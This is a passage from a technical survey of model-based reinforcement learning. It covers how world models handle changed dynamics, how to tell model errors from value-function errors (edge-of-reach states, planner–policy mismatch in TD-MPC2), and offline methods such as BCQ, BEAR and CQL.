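Another agent kept a probability for each candidate rule and updated it after every step. It succeeded in 27.3% of episodes under the training rules and 20.2% under the new ones, so working out the rule helps. However, the agent had a complete list of candidates, which an engineer rarely has for a real machine.

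### Changed physics

Pinon, Orsini and colleagues (2026), in *LeMémoire*, tested a wider range of changes. Their test suite, ShiftedWorlds, has 82 conditions in three simulated tasks: 32 in PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block; 22 in Reacher, where it moves a two-joint arm; and 28 in Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube. For example, some conditions change friction, damping, motor strength or delays, and others rotate the agent's commands so that "forward" moves it diagonally.

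The models in this study predict an encoding of the next image. They learn from data without rewards, and the planner searches for actions whose predicted result is closest to the encoding of a goal image. The method uses no value function, so these models are not value-aware.

The table shows the percentage of successful episodes in PushT for three versions of one model. The first was trained only on the original dynamics. The other two were also trained on thousands of worlds with different physics. The "training range" is the range of physics in those worlds.

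| Type of change | Conditions | Original dynamics only | Many worlds, no memory | Many worlds, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the training range | 7 | 64.9 | 56.3 | 86.3 |
| Outside the training range | 13 | 54.3 | 50.3 | 72.3 |
| Factor never varied in training | 4 | 76.5 | 66.5 | 84.5 |
| Several changes at once | 8 | 32.7 | 32.0 | 53.2 |

Training on many worlds made the model worse unless it also had a memory. A few frames of video are not enough to determine the friction or the motor strength, so a model that minimises squared error predicts the average over all the worlds that fit those frames. For example, if half of the training worlds reversed a command, the model would predict that the command does nothing.

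LeMémoire, the version with a memory, stores every transition the agent has experienced in its current world. A second network condenses these transitions into a short list of numbers, which the model receives as an extra input. The network weights stay fixed during the test. In four worlds with altered commands or a stronger pusher, the typical error in the block's predicted final position fell from 31 pixels with an empty memory to 12 after one episode and 10 after 150. When Pinon and colleagues supplied a memory from the wrong world, the success rate under several simultaneous changes was 19.8%, compared with 40.0% with an empty memory.

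Changes of a kind never seen in training were sometimes easier to handle than changes to familiar factors. In PushT, both memoryless versions handled them better than changes inside the training range. In Reacher, the version with memory succeeded in 80.5% of episodes inside the training range, 35.7% with unfamiliar factors and 28.9% outside the range. But in Cube, unfamiliar factors were the hardest group, with a success rate of 61.4%. An engineer therefore cannot rank changes by difficulty according to whether training included them. For example, a slight tilt of the table may matter less than a motor running at two and a half times its usual strength, even if motor strength varied in training.

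### An early comparison with reward shifts

Landolfi, Thomas and Ma (2019), in *A Model-based Approach for Sample-efficient Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, tested both kinds of shift with the same method. They trained a next-state model on a series of movement tasks for simulated robots. For each new task, they trained a policy from scratch inside the model before collecting any new data.

In the reward shift, robots that had trained only on forward target speeds had to match backward ones. Policies trained inside the old model still did better than MAML, a method that transfers a policy instead of a model. In the dynamics shifts, a four-legged robot called the ant had to walk with half the usual friction or with one leg disabled. Training inside the old model was less effective in these tests, and the ant needed new data to adapt. Its return was about 400 with a disabled leg and about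 1,000 when intact.

This supports the claim that reward shifts are the easy case, but the comparison was uneven. The method received the new reward function but had to learn the new dynamics from experience. An ant with three working legs may also be unable to earn 1,000 even with a perfect model, so model error may not explain the whole drop. And since the model predicted next states, its training did not encourage it to drop details that were irrelevant to the old reward.

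### A model that passes every check

Testing a model on more data does not help if the data never includes the situation that matters. Aguilar Martín (2026) showed this in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* with code world models, in which a language model writes a program that predicts the next state. The program passes the usual check if it reproduces a sample of recorded transitions.

In one experiment, a cart starts near position 0 on a line. It can earn a reward of about 0.3 per step at positions below −6 or about 1 per step at positions above 12, but a wall blocks the way to the larger reward. One model of the cart is exactly right except that it omits the wall. A planner with the true dynamics goes left, but a planner with this model drives right and stays pinned against the wall in every episode, losing almost all of the reward it could have earned.

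If a random episode hits the wall with probability $r$, then $N$ independent episodes all miss it with probability

$$(1-r)^N.$$

With the wall at position 10, $r$ is 0.0024. A sample of 40 random episodes contains no collisions with the wall 91% of the time, and the engineer would need about 1,250 episodes for a 95% chance of at least one. Requiring the model to fit the data more closely would not help, because the model is already exact on every transition that does not involve the wall.

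When the sample did include a collision with a simple barrier like this one, OpenAI's GPT-5 models wrote the correct rule in 105 of 111 attempts. When the obstacle was a two-dimensional region, they failed in all 156 attempts, even though the data included contacts with it. So a learner needs the right kind of evidence, but may still be unable to infer the rule from it.

Aguilar Martín also calculated the region of states and actions in which a sampled check is guaranteed to catch such an error, assuming the model's predictions change only gradually between neighbouring states. This region contained about 2% of the states and actions at which the misled planner queried its model. The check used random actions, while the planner mostly simulated driving fast to the right.

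A value-aware loss would also have failed to reveal the missing wall, although these programs are not value-aware models. The loss compares the model with recorded transitions, and this model matches all of them if none involves the wall. The same problem arises when the dynamics change after the agent has collected its data. If workers built the wall then, the model would still score perfectly on every test that uses the old data.

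### Designing a test

A useful test changes one factor of the dynamics at a time and keeps the reward, images and starting states the same. ShiftedWorlds does not always do this. Its Reacher conditions outside the training range include a darker image, and two of the four Reacher combinations add blur or noise. A failure there could come from the image encoder rather than the dynamics model. It also helps to test each factor at several levels. In PushT, training covered friction from 0 to 0.75, and the test used 0.5, 1.5 and 2.0. Combinations should come after the single changes, because otherwise it is unclear which change caused a failure.

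The engineer should also record how far each condition lies from the training data. The size of a change in a setting can be misleading, because multiplying the mass of the cube by 18.7 moved the final positions of the cube and gripper by only 1.4 cm on average. Pinon and colleagues therefore measured distance by behaviour. They replayed the same recorded actions from 32 starting states in every world and compared where the objects ended up. The novelty of a test world's behaviour is its distance from the nearest training world. By this measure, reversed commands in Reacher were less novel than other changes in the "never varied" group, since training had included some reversed commands of a different strength.

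For a value-aware model, a second useful distance is the gap, in units of value, between the model's prediction and the average value of next states sampled under the new dynamics. This gap is 4 for the worn bridge, but it would be 0 for a change that alters only the appearance of the far bank. The gap is only as accurate as the values used to compute it, so it cannot be trusted for states like the flooded area.

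A drop in return means little without a reference, as the disabled ant shows. Aguilar Martín compares the return of the planner that uses the model with two others, a planner that uses the true dynamics and a policy that acts at random:

$$\text{cost}=\frac{J_{\text{true}}-J_{\text{model}}}{J_{\text{true}}-J_{\text{random}}}$$

Normalized regret is the return lost by planning with the model instead of the true dynamics, divided by the return lost by acting at random. It is 0 when the model is as useful as the true dynamics and 1 when planning with it earns no more than acting at random. With a slip probability of 0.5, the road is worth 6 and the bridge 5, so choosing at random earns 5.5 on average. The old model still sends the robot over the bridge, so its normalized regret is $(6-5)/(6-5.5)=2$, which is worse than choosing at random. The engineer should also report the returns, because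 the ratio becomes unstable when planning with the true dynamics earns barely more than acting at random.

Both planners should use the same search and budget, so that only the model differs. Even then, the result of the planner with the true dynamics is not an upper limit on performance. In a smaller, 16-cell version of TAPE where every rule is solvable, that planner reached the goal in only 10% of episodes under one chaotic rule, while a learning agent trained on that rule alone succeeded in 95%. If resources allow, the engineer can also train a new agent in the changed environment as a second reference.

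The test should also examine the plans that the agent actually chooses, since planning favours actions whose value the model overestimates. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, recommend measuring the gap between predicted and real value for policies optimised against the model. If $\hat\pi$ is such a policy and $M'$ the new dynamics, the gap is

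$$J_{\hat M}(\hat\pi)-J_{M'}(\hat\pi).$$

For the robot on the worn bridge, this gap is $9-5=4$. Yu and colleagues looked at roughly forty recent works that used world models for robots and similar agents, and found essentially none that reported the gap. Many reported how well the model continues a recorded sequence, which is an easier test. Models that do well when they start from real observations often get much worse when they continue from their own predictions.

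The test has to use the planner that the engineer will deploy. On the cart, a planner that drew each imagined action independently behaved the same with and without the wall in its model. Its random pushes to the left and right largely cancelled out, so no imagined cart travelled far enough to reach the distant rewards. Leaving the wall out of the model made the planner behave worse only when it also considered long pushes in one direction.

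### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares a value-aware model with a next-state model under the same dynamics shift. The closest is an additional experiment by Hamrick and colleagues, who trained MuZero to reconstruct its observations as well as to predict rewards, values and policies. This made the model slightly more accurate and changed the agent's behaviour little, but they did not test this version under changed dynamics. According to He and colleagues, losses with more detailed targets may generalise better when data is scarce, but they left the question to later work.

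A fair comparison would change only the model's loss and keep the same data, network size, planner and method of learning values. VaGraM and maximum likelihood would be suitable losses to compare on the Hopper robot, because Voelcker and colleagues have already compared them under fixed dynamics. An engineer could first change something that always affected the value, such as a motor's strength. A second test could make a previously irrelevant part of the state important, for example by letting one of the distracting dimensions control the floor's friction.

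The value-aware model will probably be at a particular disadvantage in the second test, because its loss put little weight on errors in that dimension. The comparison should include both small and large networks, because VaGraM's advantage under fixed dynamics depended on network size, and its disadvantage after a shift may too.

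## Telling a wrong model from a wrong value function

An agent that fails after a change in the dynamics may have a wrong model, a wrong value function or both. The engineer needs to find out which, because each fault needs a different repair.

### How one wrong value spreads

At the collapsed bridge, the robot's value network outputs $+12$ for the flooded area, whose true value is $-20$. An agent that learns by acting in the environment would normally go there and correct its estimate. The error persists if the agent bootstraps from the flooded area's value but never updates it.

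Suppose the robot trains only on three-step rollouts that all start at a road junction. It can take a road worth 6, or follow a towpath to the riverbank and from there enter the flooded area. The second route earns nothing along the way, and $\gamma=0.9$. A rollout can reach the flooded area only on its last step, so the robot never tries an action there, even in imagination. Three updates carry the error back to the junction:

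1. The riverbank's value becomes $0.9\times12=10.8$.
2. The towpath's value becomes $0.9\times10.8=9.72$.
3. The junction's value becomes $\max(6,\ 0.9\times9.72)=8.75$.

The robot now prefers the towpath, although its true value is $0.9^3\times(-20)=-14.6$. The model correctly predicts that the towpath leads to the flooded area.

If the network had output $-30$, which is also wrong, the robot would have stayed on the road and lost nothing. Taking the maximum selects the overestimates, and the largest overestimate tends to grow with the number of unfamiliar states the agent can choose from. For example, if five states are all worth 0 and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, the highest estimate averages 11.6.

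In a neural network the error can also grow, because training on one state changes the output for similar states. Suppose the output for the flooded area stays 20% above the output for the riverbank. When the riverbank's value rises to 10.8, the flooded area's value rises to 12.96. The next update raises them to 11.66 and 14.0. Each update adds 8%, because $0.9\times1.2=1.08$. Starting from 10.8, the riverbank's value would be about 24,000 after 100 updates, although no reward has changed.

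### The edge-of-reach problem

Model-free offline agents often bootstrap from actions missing from the data, a problem that methods such as BCQ and CQL are designed to prevent. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, showed that agents with a model can have the same problem with states instead, even though they can try any action in the model.

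Some offline agents use next-state models, which are not value-aware. These agents start short rollouts from recorded states and train their policy and value function on both imagined and real data. Short rollouts keep the model's errors from building up. Many methods also subtract a penalty from the reward where the model is uncertain. If model errors were the only problem, a perfect model would give the best results.

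Sims and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned model with the real simulator and leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. The uncertainty penalties then become zero, so the result applies to every method that uses one. The table shows average scores over three datasets for each simulated robot, where 100 is about expert level. MOBILE was a leading method with an uncertainty penalty, and RAVL is the remedy Sims and colleagues proposed.

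| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

With the true dynamics, MOBILE lost more than 80% of its score on five of the nine datasets, but its scores on two of the HalfCheetah datasets barely changed.

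Sims and colleagues traced the failure to states that a rollout can reach only on its last step. Let $\rho_{t,\pi}(s)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ after $t$ steps from a recorded starting state. With deterministic dynamics and rollouts of $k$ steps, $s$ is an edge-of-reach state if

$$\rho_{k,\pi}(s)>0\ \text{ for some }\pi,\qquad \rho_{t,\pi}(s)=0\ \text{ for every }\pi\text{ and every }t<k.$$

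With random dynamics, a small threshold replaces the zero. The agent uses the values of these states as targets but never updates them. An error of $\epsilon$ in such a value can add as much as $\gamma^{k-t}\epsilon$ to the error at step $t$ of the rollout. In the robot example, the flooded area's error of 32 becomes $0.9^3\times32=23.3$ at the junction, which is the gap between 8.75 and $-14.6$.

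To isolate the cause, Sims and colleagues built a two-dimensional environment in which each action moves the agent by a chosen amount, so that $s'=s+a$. The agent trained with the exact dynamics on 10-step rollouts from a central square, although a full episode had 30 steps. It improved for the first 25 rounds of training. Then its policy began to favor states and actions it had never tried, and after about 160 rounds it was reaching edge-of-reach states. Its value estimates exploded, and the final policy moved toward an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of the rewards. When the researchers inserted the correct values at edge-of-reach states alone, which were only 0.4% of the states that came up in training, the agent learned the task.

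The evidence from the simulated robots is less direct. On one Walker2d dataset, an agent with a learned model and no penalty estimated values above $10^{10}$. Values that high would require rewards of about $10^8$ per step at $\gamma=0.99$. The rewards in its rollouts averaged about 4, the same as in the real simulator, so errors in predicted reward cannot explain the high value estimates.

RAVL, short for Reach-Aware Value Learning, trains $N$ value networks, usually ten, and bootstraps from the lowest of their estimates:

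$$Q^n(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\min_{i=1,\dots,N}Q^i\big(s',\pi(s')\big)\qquad\text{for }n=1,\dots,N$$

The networks tend to disagree about states they have not trained on. If their estimates for the flooded area ranged from $-15$ to $+12$, the riverbank's value would become $0.9\times(-15)=-13.5$, and the robot would stay on the road. If all ten output $+12$, taking the minimum would change nothing, so RAVL also includes a training term that keeps the networks different from each other.

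Model-free agents already used this minimum, but in them it penalises every action that differs much from the recorded ones. In RAVL, the current policy chooses all the actions in the rollouts, so the penalty falls mainly on unfamiliar final states. The policy can therefore move further from the recorded behaviour.

Sims and colleagues suggest that uncertainty penalties had helped partly by accident, because model uncertainty is high far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie. They found correlations of only 0.27 to 0.49 between one such penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's value networks, so the penalties probably have other effects too. Models on these benchmarks are also unusually accurate. On a harder, image-based benchmark, RAVL worked better with an uncertainty penalty than without one, which suggests that model errors also mattered there.

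### Longer rollouts

A longer rollout gives less weight to the final value. The agent's target for the first state and action has the same form as a plan's score, so in a rollout of $H$ imagined steps it multiplies the final value by $\gamma^H$. At $\gamma=0.99$, this factor is 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, used this in their agent NEUBAY. It predicts next states, so it is not value-aware, and it applies no uncertainty penalty. It ends a rollout when ensemble disagreement exceeds the highest level in the data, which often allowed rollouts of 64 to 512 steps. When Ni and colleagues lowered the limit to the 90th percentile of disagreement, rollouts became much shorter, the average score on 12 datasets for the same three robots fell from 80.1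 to 22.5, and the estimated values rose far above the real returns.

This confirms that short rollouts can cause severe overestimation, but it does not isolate edge-of-reach states as the cause, because shortening a rollout gives more weight to every wrong value at its end, including values that the agent does update. Long rollouts are also not always enough. Adding an uncertainty penalty raised NEUBAY's score on one Hopper dataset from 54.2 to 105.8. In mazes with a simulated ant, NEUBAY averaged 28.8, while the best other model-based method averaged 64.9. Ni and colleagues attribute this partly to contacts with the maze that are hard to model.

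*Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes the same trade-off, in which bootstrapping errors accumulate with short rollouts and model errors with long ones. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) cites experiments by Palenicek and colleagues in which the gains from longer rollouts diminished even under the true dynamics.

### When the planner and the value function follow different policies

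TD-MPC2 is a value-aware agent for continuous control, with an auxiliary loss that trains its model to predict its own encodings. It learns by acting in the environment, so it should be able to correct its mistakes. But its value function often learns about actions the agent does not take.

TD-MPC2 has a planner, which chooses the actions, and a policy network, which suggests actions to the planner. The target for the value function is

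$$y_t=r_t+\gamma\,Q\big(z_{t+1},\pi(z_{t+1})\big),$$

where $z$ is the encoded state and $\pi$ the policy network. The reward comes from the planner's action, but the next value is for an action from the policy network. If the planner avoids that action, no experience corrects its value. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) calls this mismatch actor divergence.

*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an example of six states, two of them final. The agent overestimates the value of the worse final state. When it starts on the left, looking one step ahead is enough to find the better final state, so it never visits the worse one and the error remains. When it starts on the right, the same error leads it to the worse state. An agent that only followed its value estimates would have gone there at once and corrected the error.

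Lin and colleagues also compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the returns its policy network earned over 100 episodes. The estimates were 15% too high for a hopping robot with 4 action dimensions and 231% too high for a trotting dog with 36. For a humanoid with 61, they were 746% too high on a sliding task and 2,159% too high on a running task.

A bound that they take from the 2020 paper shows why a better model cannot remove such errors. For a planner that looks $H$ steps ahead, the loss compared with the best possible return is at most

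$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma^H}\Big[C+\frac{\epsilon_p}{2}+\gamma^H\xi\Big].$$

In the bound, $C$ is the effect of model errors and grows with the plan length $H$, $\epsilon_p$ measures imperfect search, and $\xi$ is the largest difference between the value function and the optimal values. A perfect model makes $C$ zero but leaves $\xi$ unchanged. At $\gamma=0.99$, the bound multiplies $\xi$ by 65 for three-step plans and by 2.2 for 64-step plans.

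The 2020 paper reduces the mismatch by keeping the planner close to the policy network. Lin and colleagues instead keep the policy network close to the planner, so that the planner can still explore. Their policy loss is

$$-\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+\beta\log\mu(a\mid s)\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the planner's recorded distribution of actions. The term with $\alpha$ encourages varied actions, and the term with $\beta$ discourages actions that the planner would not take. This greatly reduced the overestimates and more than doubled TD-MPC2's average score on 13 humanoid tasks. On the two tasks where they tried it, a policy network that only imitated the planner did almost as well, so avoiding unfamiliar actions probably accounts for most of the gain.

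A comparison with the planner's returns can give a different picture from a comparison with the policy network's returns. Ye and Elsheikh (2026), in *DPMPC*, split the error in the value function $V$ into two parts:

$$V-V^{\text{planner}}=\big(V-V^{\text{policy}}\big)+\big(V^{\text{policy}}-V^{\text{planner}}\big)$$

The first part is an error in estimating the policy network's value, and the second comes from the mismatch between the policy network and the planner. They can partly cancel, so the total error can be smaller than either part. If the value function predicts 120, the policy network earns 80 and the planner earns 110, the parts are $+40$ and $-30$, and the total error is 10.

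Ye and Elsheikh argue that part of the mismatch remains because most of these policy networks output a single bell curve over actions. If the planner sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, a bell curve centred between them gives the highest probability to hitting it. Their agent uses a diffusion model, which can represent several separate good actions. On the running humanoid, its value error fell to 6.8% after two million steps, compared with 29.4% and 75.9% for two earlier agents that also bring the policy network closer to the planner. These figures combine both parts of the error, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from a smaller mismatch.

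TD-MPC2 can also underestimate values. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports that a version trained without the planner greatly underestimated the value of a much stronger agent's actions on the running dog task, and gave nearly the same value to every episode. Training with the planner made these errors much smaller, apparently because the planner's random search had found more of the good actions. Keeping the policy network close to the planner does not help if neither has found the better behaviour.

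Boyalakuntla and colleagues extended Lin and colleagues' agent without changing the design of its model or planner. Among other changes, they lowered the value at the end of a plan when several value networks disagreed about it. With all the changes, the average return on a difficult balancing task rose from 98 to 387, but without this penalty it rose only to 206. On a hurdle task, it rose from 199 to 466 with the penalty and to 296 without it. The value function therefore probably limited the original agent's performance, but results varied widely across the three training runs.

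Model errors matter in these agents too. *EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) averaged each plan's score over several learned models and planning depths. Together with a few other changes, this matched an earlier agent's final performance with 57% fewer environment steps. In a thesis of the same name, Evers (2026) found that the averaging made it harder for the planner to exploit a single model's errors.

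### Finding the fault

An engineer can begin with recorded episodes from the changed environment and does not need a simulator. The model replays the first $H$ actions that the agent really took, and predicts rewards $\hat r_t$ and a final state $\hat s_H$. The record contains the real rewards $r_t$, the real state $s_H$ and the discounted return $G_H$ that the agent earned from there. With the value function $v$, the predicted return minus the realised return equals

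$$\underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t(\hat r_t-r_t)+\gamma^H\big[v(\hat s_H)-v(s_H)\big]}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\gamma^H\big[v(s_H)-G_H\big]}_{\text{value function}}.$$

For a model with hidden states, the engineer obtains $v(s_H)$ by encoding the real observations up to step $H$. Single episodes are noisy, so the engineer should average each part over many similar ones. For the robot's bridge, with one undiscounted step, the averages are:

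| Change | Predicted return | Value of states really reached | Realised return | Model error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of crossings end in a slip | 9 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Bridge leads to the flooded area | 9 | 12 | −20 | −3 | 32 |
| Toll, with old values | 9 | 9 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Toll, with new values | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

The two rows for the toll show why the engineer should repeat the calculation after every repair. At first, the old values account for the whole error. Once the robot has learned the new values, the error comes from the model, which still predicts the ferry landing.

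If the value error is large in an agent like TD-MPC2, the engineer can run the policy network alone from the same states. The difference between its return and the planner's return is the part of the error due to the mismatch between the policy and the planner.

The growth of values during training also helps distinguish a wrong model from a wrong value function. No correct value can exceed $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which is 1,000 for rewards of at most 10 and $\gamma=0.99$. Values below this limit can still be badly wrong. If values exceed it while the rewards in the rollouts stay realistic, bootstrapping is the cause. If the predicted rewards are too high, the reward model and the states in which those rewards occur are worth checking.

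With a simulator of the changed environment, the engineer can replace one part of the agent at a time. In the first test, the planner uses the true dynamics with the old value function. In the second, the engineer keeps the old model and corrects values only at suspect states. These include states that serve as bootstrapping targets but never receive an update, and states on which several value networks disagree. To estimate a state's correct value, the engineer runs the agent's policy from that state to the end of the episode many times and averages the returns. As a control, the engineer corrects the same number of randomly chosen states.

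| What the engineer replaces | Result | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Model only | Return recovers | Model |
| Model only | Little change | Value function, policy network or search |
| Model only | Return falls | Value function, in states the old model did not predict |
| Suspect values only | Return recovers | Values of those states |
| Suspect values only | Little change | Model, or values elsewhere |
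| Both | Return recovers only now | Both |

The MuZero agents in new mazes fit the second row, because giving them the real simulator helped only a little. The robot at the collapsed bridge needs both corrections.

These tests leave the rest of the agent unchanged, so they cannot reveal a fault in the training procedure. To find one, the engineer has to retrain the agent with the true dynamics and the usual rollout length, as Sims and colleagues did. If its values explode, the engineer can then lengthen the rollouts or correct the values at their ends. If the agent trains well with the true dynamics but badly with its learned model, the model is more likely at fault. The engineer should set uncertainty penalties to zero in both runs, because a penalty that applies only with the learned model would be a second difference between them.

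## Keeping value estimates inside the data

BCQ, BEAR, Conservative Q-Learning and implicit Q-learning are well-known methods for protecting an offline agent from wrong value estimates. None of them learns a model of the dynamics, so none is value-aware, but some model-based agents have borrowed parts of them.

One example illustrates all four. A log records 100 visits by a delivery robot to a junction. The robot turned left 90 times, each time for a delivery worth 5, and right 10 times, each time for a delivery worth 9. It never took the third exit, a dirt track, for which its value network happens to output 12. Ordinary Q-learning would choose the track and use the value of 12 to update its estimates for earlier states.

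### BCQ: choose among recorded actions

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, tested how a standard agent copes with a fixed dataset. They trained DDPG, a relative of Q-learning for continuous actions, on three datasets from the Hopper robot:

- everything another DDPG agent had experienced in a million steps, with a lot of random noise in its actions;
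- the experience of a second DDPG agent that was learning at the same time;
- a million steps by a trained expert.

The offline agent did much worse than the agent that collected the data in all three cases. The second case is the most surprising, because both agents used the same algorithm and learned from the same data. Only one of them chose the actions, and the offline agent did worse in every trial. With the expert's data, the offline agent soon preferred actions that the expert had never taken, and its value estimates diverged. Fujimoto and colleagues called this problem extrapolation error.

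Their remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning, takes the maximum only over actions that the dataset $\mathcal D$ contains for the next state. With a table of values and a learning rate $\eta$, the update is

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,Q(s,a)+\eta\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a':\,(s',a')\in\mathcal D}Q(s',a')\Big].$$

At the junction, the agent compares 5 with 9 and ignores the 12. If the environment is deterministic and the log consists of complete trajectories, the resulting policy does at least as well from every state in the log as the policy that collected the data.

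A robot with continuous actions almost never repeats one exactly. BCQ, the version for neural networks, therefore trains a generative model that proposes $n$ actions similar to the recorded ones. Another network adjusts each proposal by at most $\Phi$, and the agent takes the proposal with the highest estimated value. In Fujimoto and colleagues' experiments, BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the data-collecting policy on every task. When the data came from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time, BCQ did much better than this noisy expert.

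### Expecting the worst from unseen actions

A second interpretation of BCQ's rule follows from another result in the same paper. Ordinary tabular Q-learning finds the best policy for an environment built from the frequencies in the log. In that environment, every unrecorded action ends the episode with a reward equal to the action's initial value in the table, which no update ever changes.

Suppose the engineer sets all starting values to the lowest possible value. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, this is the value of receiving −1 forever:

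$$-1-0.99-0.99^2-\dots=\frac{-1}{1-0.99}=-100$$

No recorded action can be worth less than −100, so the maximum can always be taken over recorded actions. Ordinary Q-learning then gives the same values as BCQ's rule, as long as every recorded state is final or has a recorded action. Restricting the update to the data therefore amounts to assuming that taking any unrecorded action earns the lowest possible reward from then on.

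Ni and colleagues describe conservatism in general as a form of robustness. If $\mathfrak M_{\mathcal D}$ is the set of all models that agree with the data, a conservative agent looks for

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{m\in\mathfrak M_{\mathcal D}}J_m(\pi).$$

The data determines what each model in the set predicts for recorded actions, and the worst model predicts disaster for every other action. This protects the agent only against outcomes that the log doesn't determine. If the planks of the bridge wear smooth after the log ends, the agent still values crossing at 9 because crossing is a recorded action. The rule also treats the recorded frequencies as accurate, so a log with a single, successful crossing would give the bridge a value of 10.

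An agent that expects the worst of unseen actions earns less when one of them is good. On the packing machine, the agent would rightly avoid high speed when that speed earned 11, but after the rise to 14 it would keep to normal speed and earn 16 instead of 18.7. Ni and colleagues demonstrated the same problem with two slot-machine arms. The data covered only one arm, which paid out half the time. With a strong enough penalty, the agent always pulled that arm, however well the other one paid. An agent that had no penalty and remembered its earlier results tried the unseen arm and kept to it if it paid more, and lost only a little when it was worse.

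### BEAR: match the support, not the distribution

BCQ's generative model proposes actions about as often as they occur in the data, which pulls the policy towards imitation. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, argued that the policy only needs the same support as the data. If $\pi_{\mathcal D}(a\mid s)$ is the share of each action among those recorded in state $s$, they allow every policy in the set

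$$\Pi_\epsilon=\{\pi:\ \pi(a\mid s)=0\ \text{ whenever }\ \pi_{\mathcal D}(a\mid s)<\epsilon\}.$$

With $\epsilon=0.05$, the robot may turn right every time, although the log records a right turn in only 10% of visits. Matching the distribution also excludes the track, but is much stricter. A limit of 0.05 on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the recorded behaviour would let the robot turn right only about 20% of the time, for an average value of 5.8 instead of 9.

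The choice of $\epsilon$ is a compromise. Kumar and colleagues proved that the expected loss, compared with the best policy, is eventually at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big[C(\Pi)\,\bar\delta+\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\kappa(\Pi)\Big].$$

Here $\bar\delta$ is the average error of an update on the data, $C(\Pi)$ measures how far the allowed policies can stray from the data, and $\kappa(\Pi)$ is the loss from excluding the best policy. Allowing more policies raises $C$ and lowers $\kappa$. At the junction, $\epsilon=0.2$ would exclude the right turn and leave only the delivery worth 5.

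BEAR approximates this constraint. It draws a few actions $y_j$ from the policy and a few actions $x_i$ that imitate the recorded behaviour, and keeps the maximum mean discrepancy between the two sets small:

$$\text{MMD}^2=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,i'}k(x_i,x_{i'})-\frac2{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)+\frac1{m^2}\sum_{j,j'}k(y_j,y_{j'})$$

BEAR's measure uses a function $k$ that is large for similar actions. With few samples, the measure depends mostly on where the actions lie and little on their proportions. Four or five samples worked better than ten. *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the argument for using this measure is mostly empirical. BEAR was also unstable on some datasets with little variety.

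Kumar and colleagues found that BEAR clearly beat BCQ on data from partly trained policies, where BCQ often performed about as well as plain imitation. BCQ also did poorly on random data, where staying close to the recorded proportions of actions means acting at random. When they replaced BEAR's constraint with a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, results on data from partly trained policies got worse, even after careful tuning.

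### Conservative Q-Learning: lower the policy's values

BCQ and BEAR restrict the policy and need a model of the recorded behaviour. Conservative Q-Learning, or CQL, changes the values instead. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a penalty with weight $\alpha$ to the usual squared error between $Q(s,a)$ and its bootstrapped target $y$:

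$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big]$$

The first average lowers the values of actions the policy would choose, and the second raises the values of recorded actions. If the policy chooses the track, no recorded reward supports its value, so training lowers that value until the policy stops choosing the track. The usual implementation replaces the first average with $\log\sum_a\exp Q(s,a)$, which most strongly lowers the value of the action with the highest value.

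CQL comes with a guarantee that the estimated value of the policy is no higher than its true value. This holds for the policy's average over actions, and individual actions can still have values that are too high. For the two recorded turns, the loss has the exact solution

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)-\alpha\Big(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathcal D}(a\mid s)}-1\Big).$$

With $\alpha=0.1$ and a policy that always turns right, the right turn gets a value of $9-0.1\times9=8.1$, which is too low, while the left turn gets $5+0.1=5.1$, which is slightly too high.

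The guarantee also has several conditions:

- It covers only states in the data, and the theorem assumes that every action has some chance of occurring in each of them.
- The weight $\alpha$ must exceed a threshold. The threshold rises with $1/(1-\gamma)$ and falls with the square root of the number of visits to a state, so more data permits a smaller penalty.
- The theorem assumes a table of values. Kumar and colleagues extended it to linear functions and to an idealised type of neural network, but not to deep networks in general.
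- If the policy is still learning, it has to change slowly. In their experiments it therefore had a learning rate a tenth as large as the value network's.

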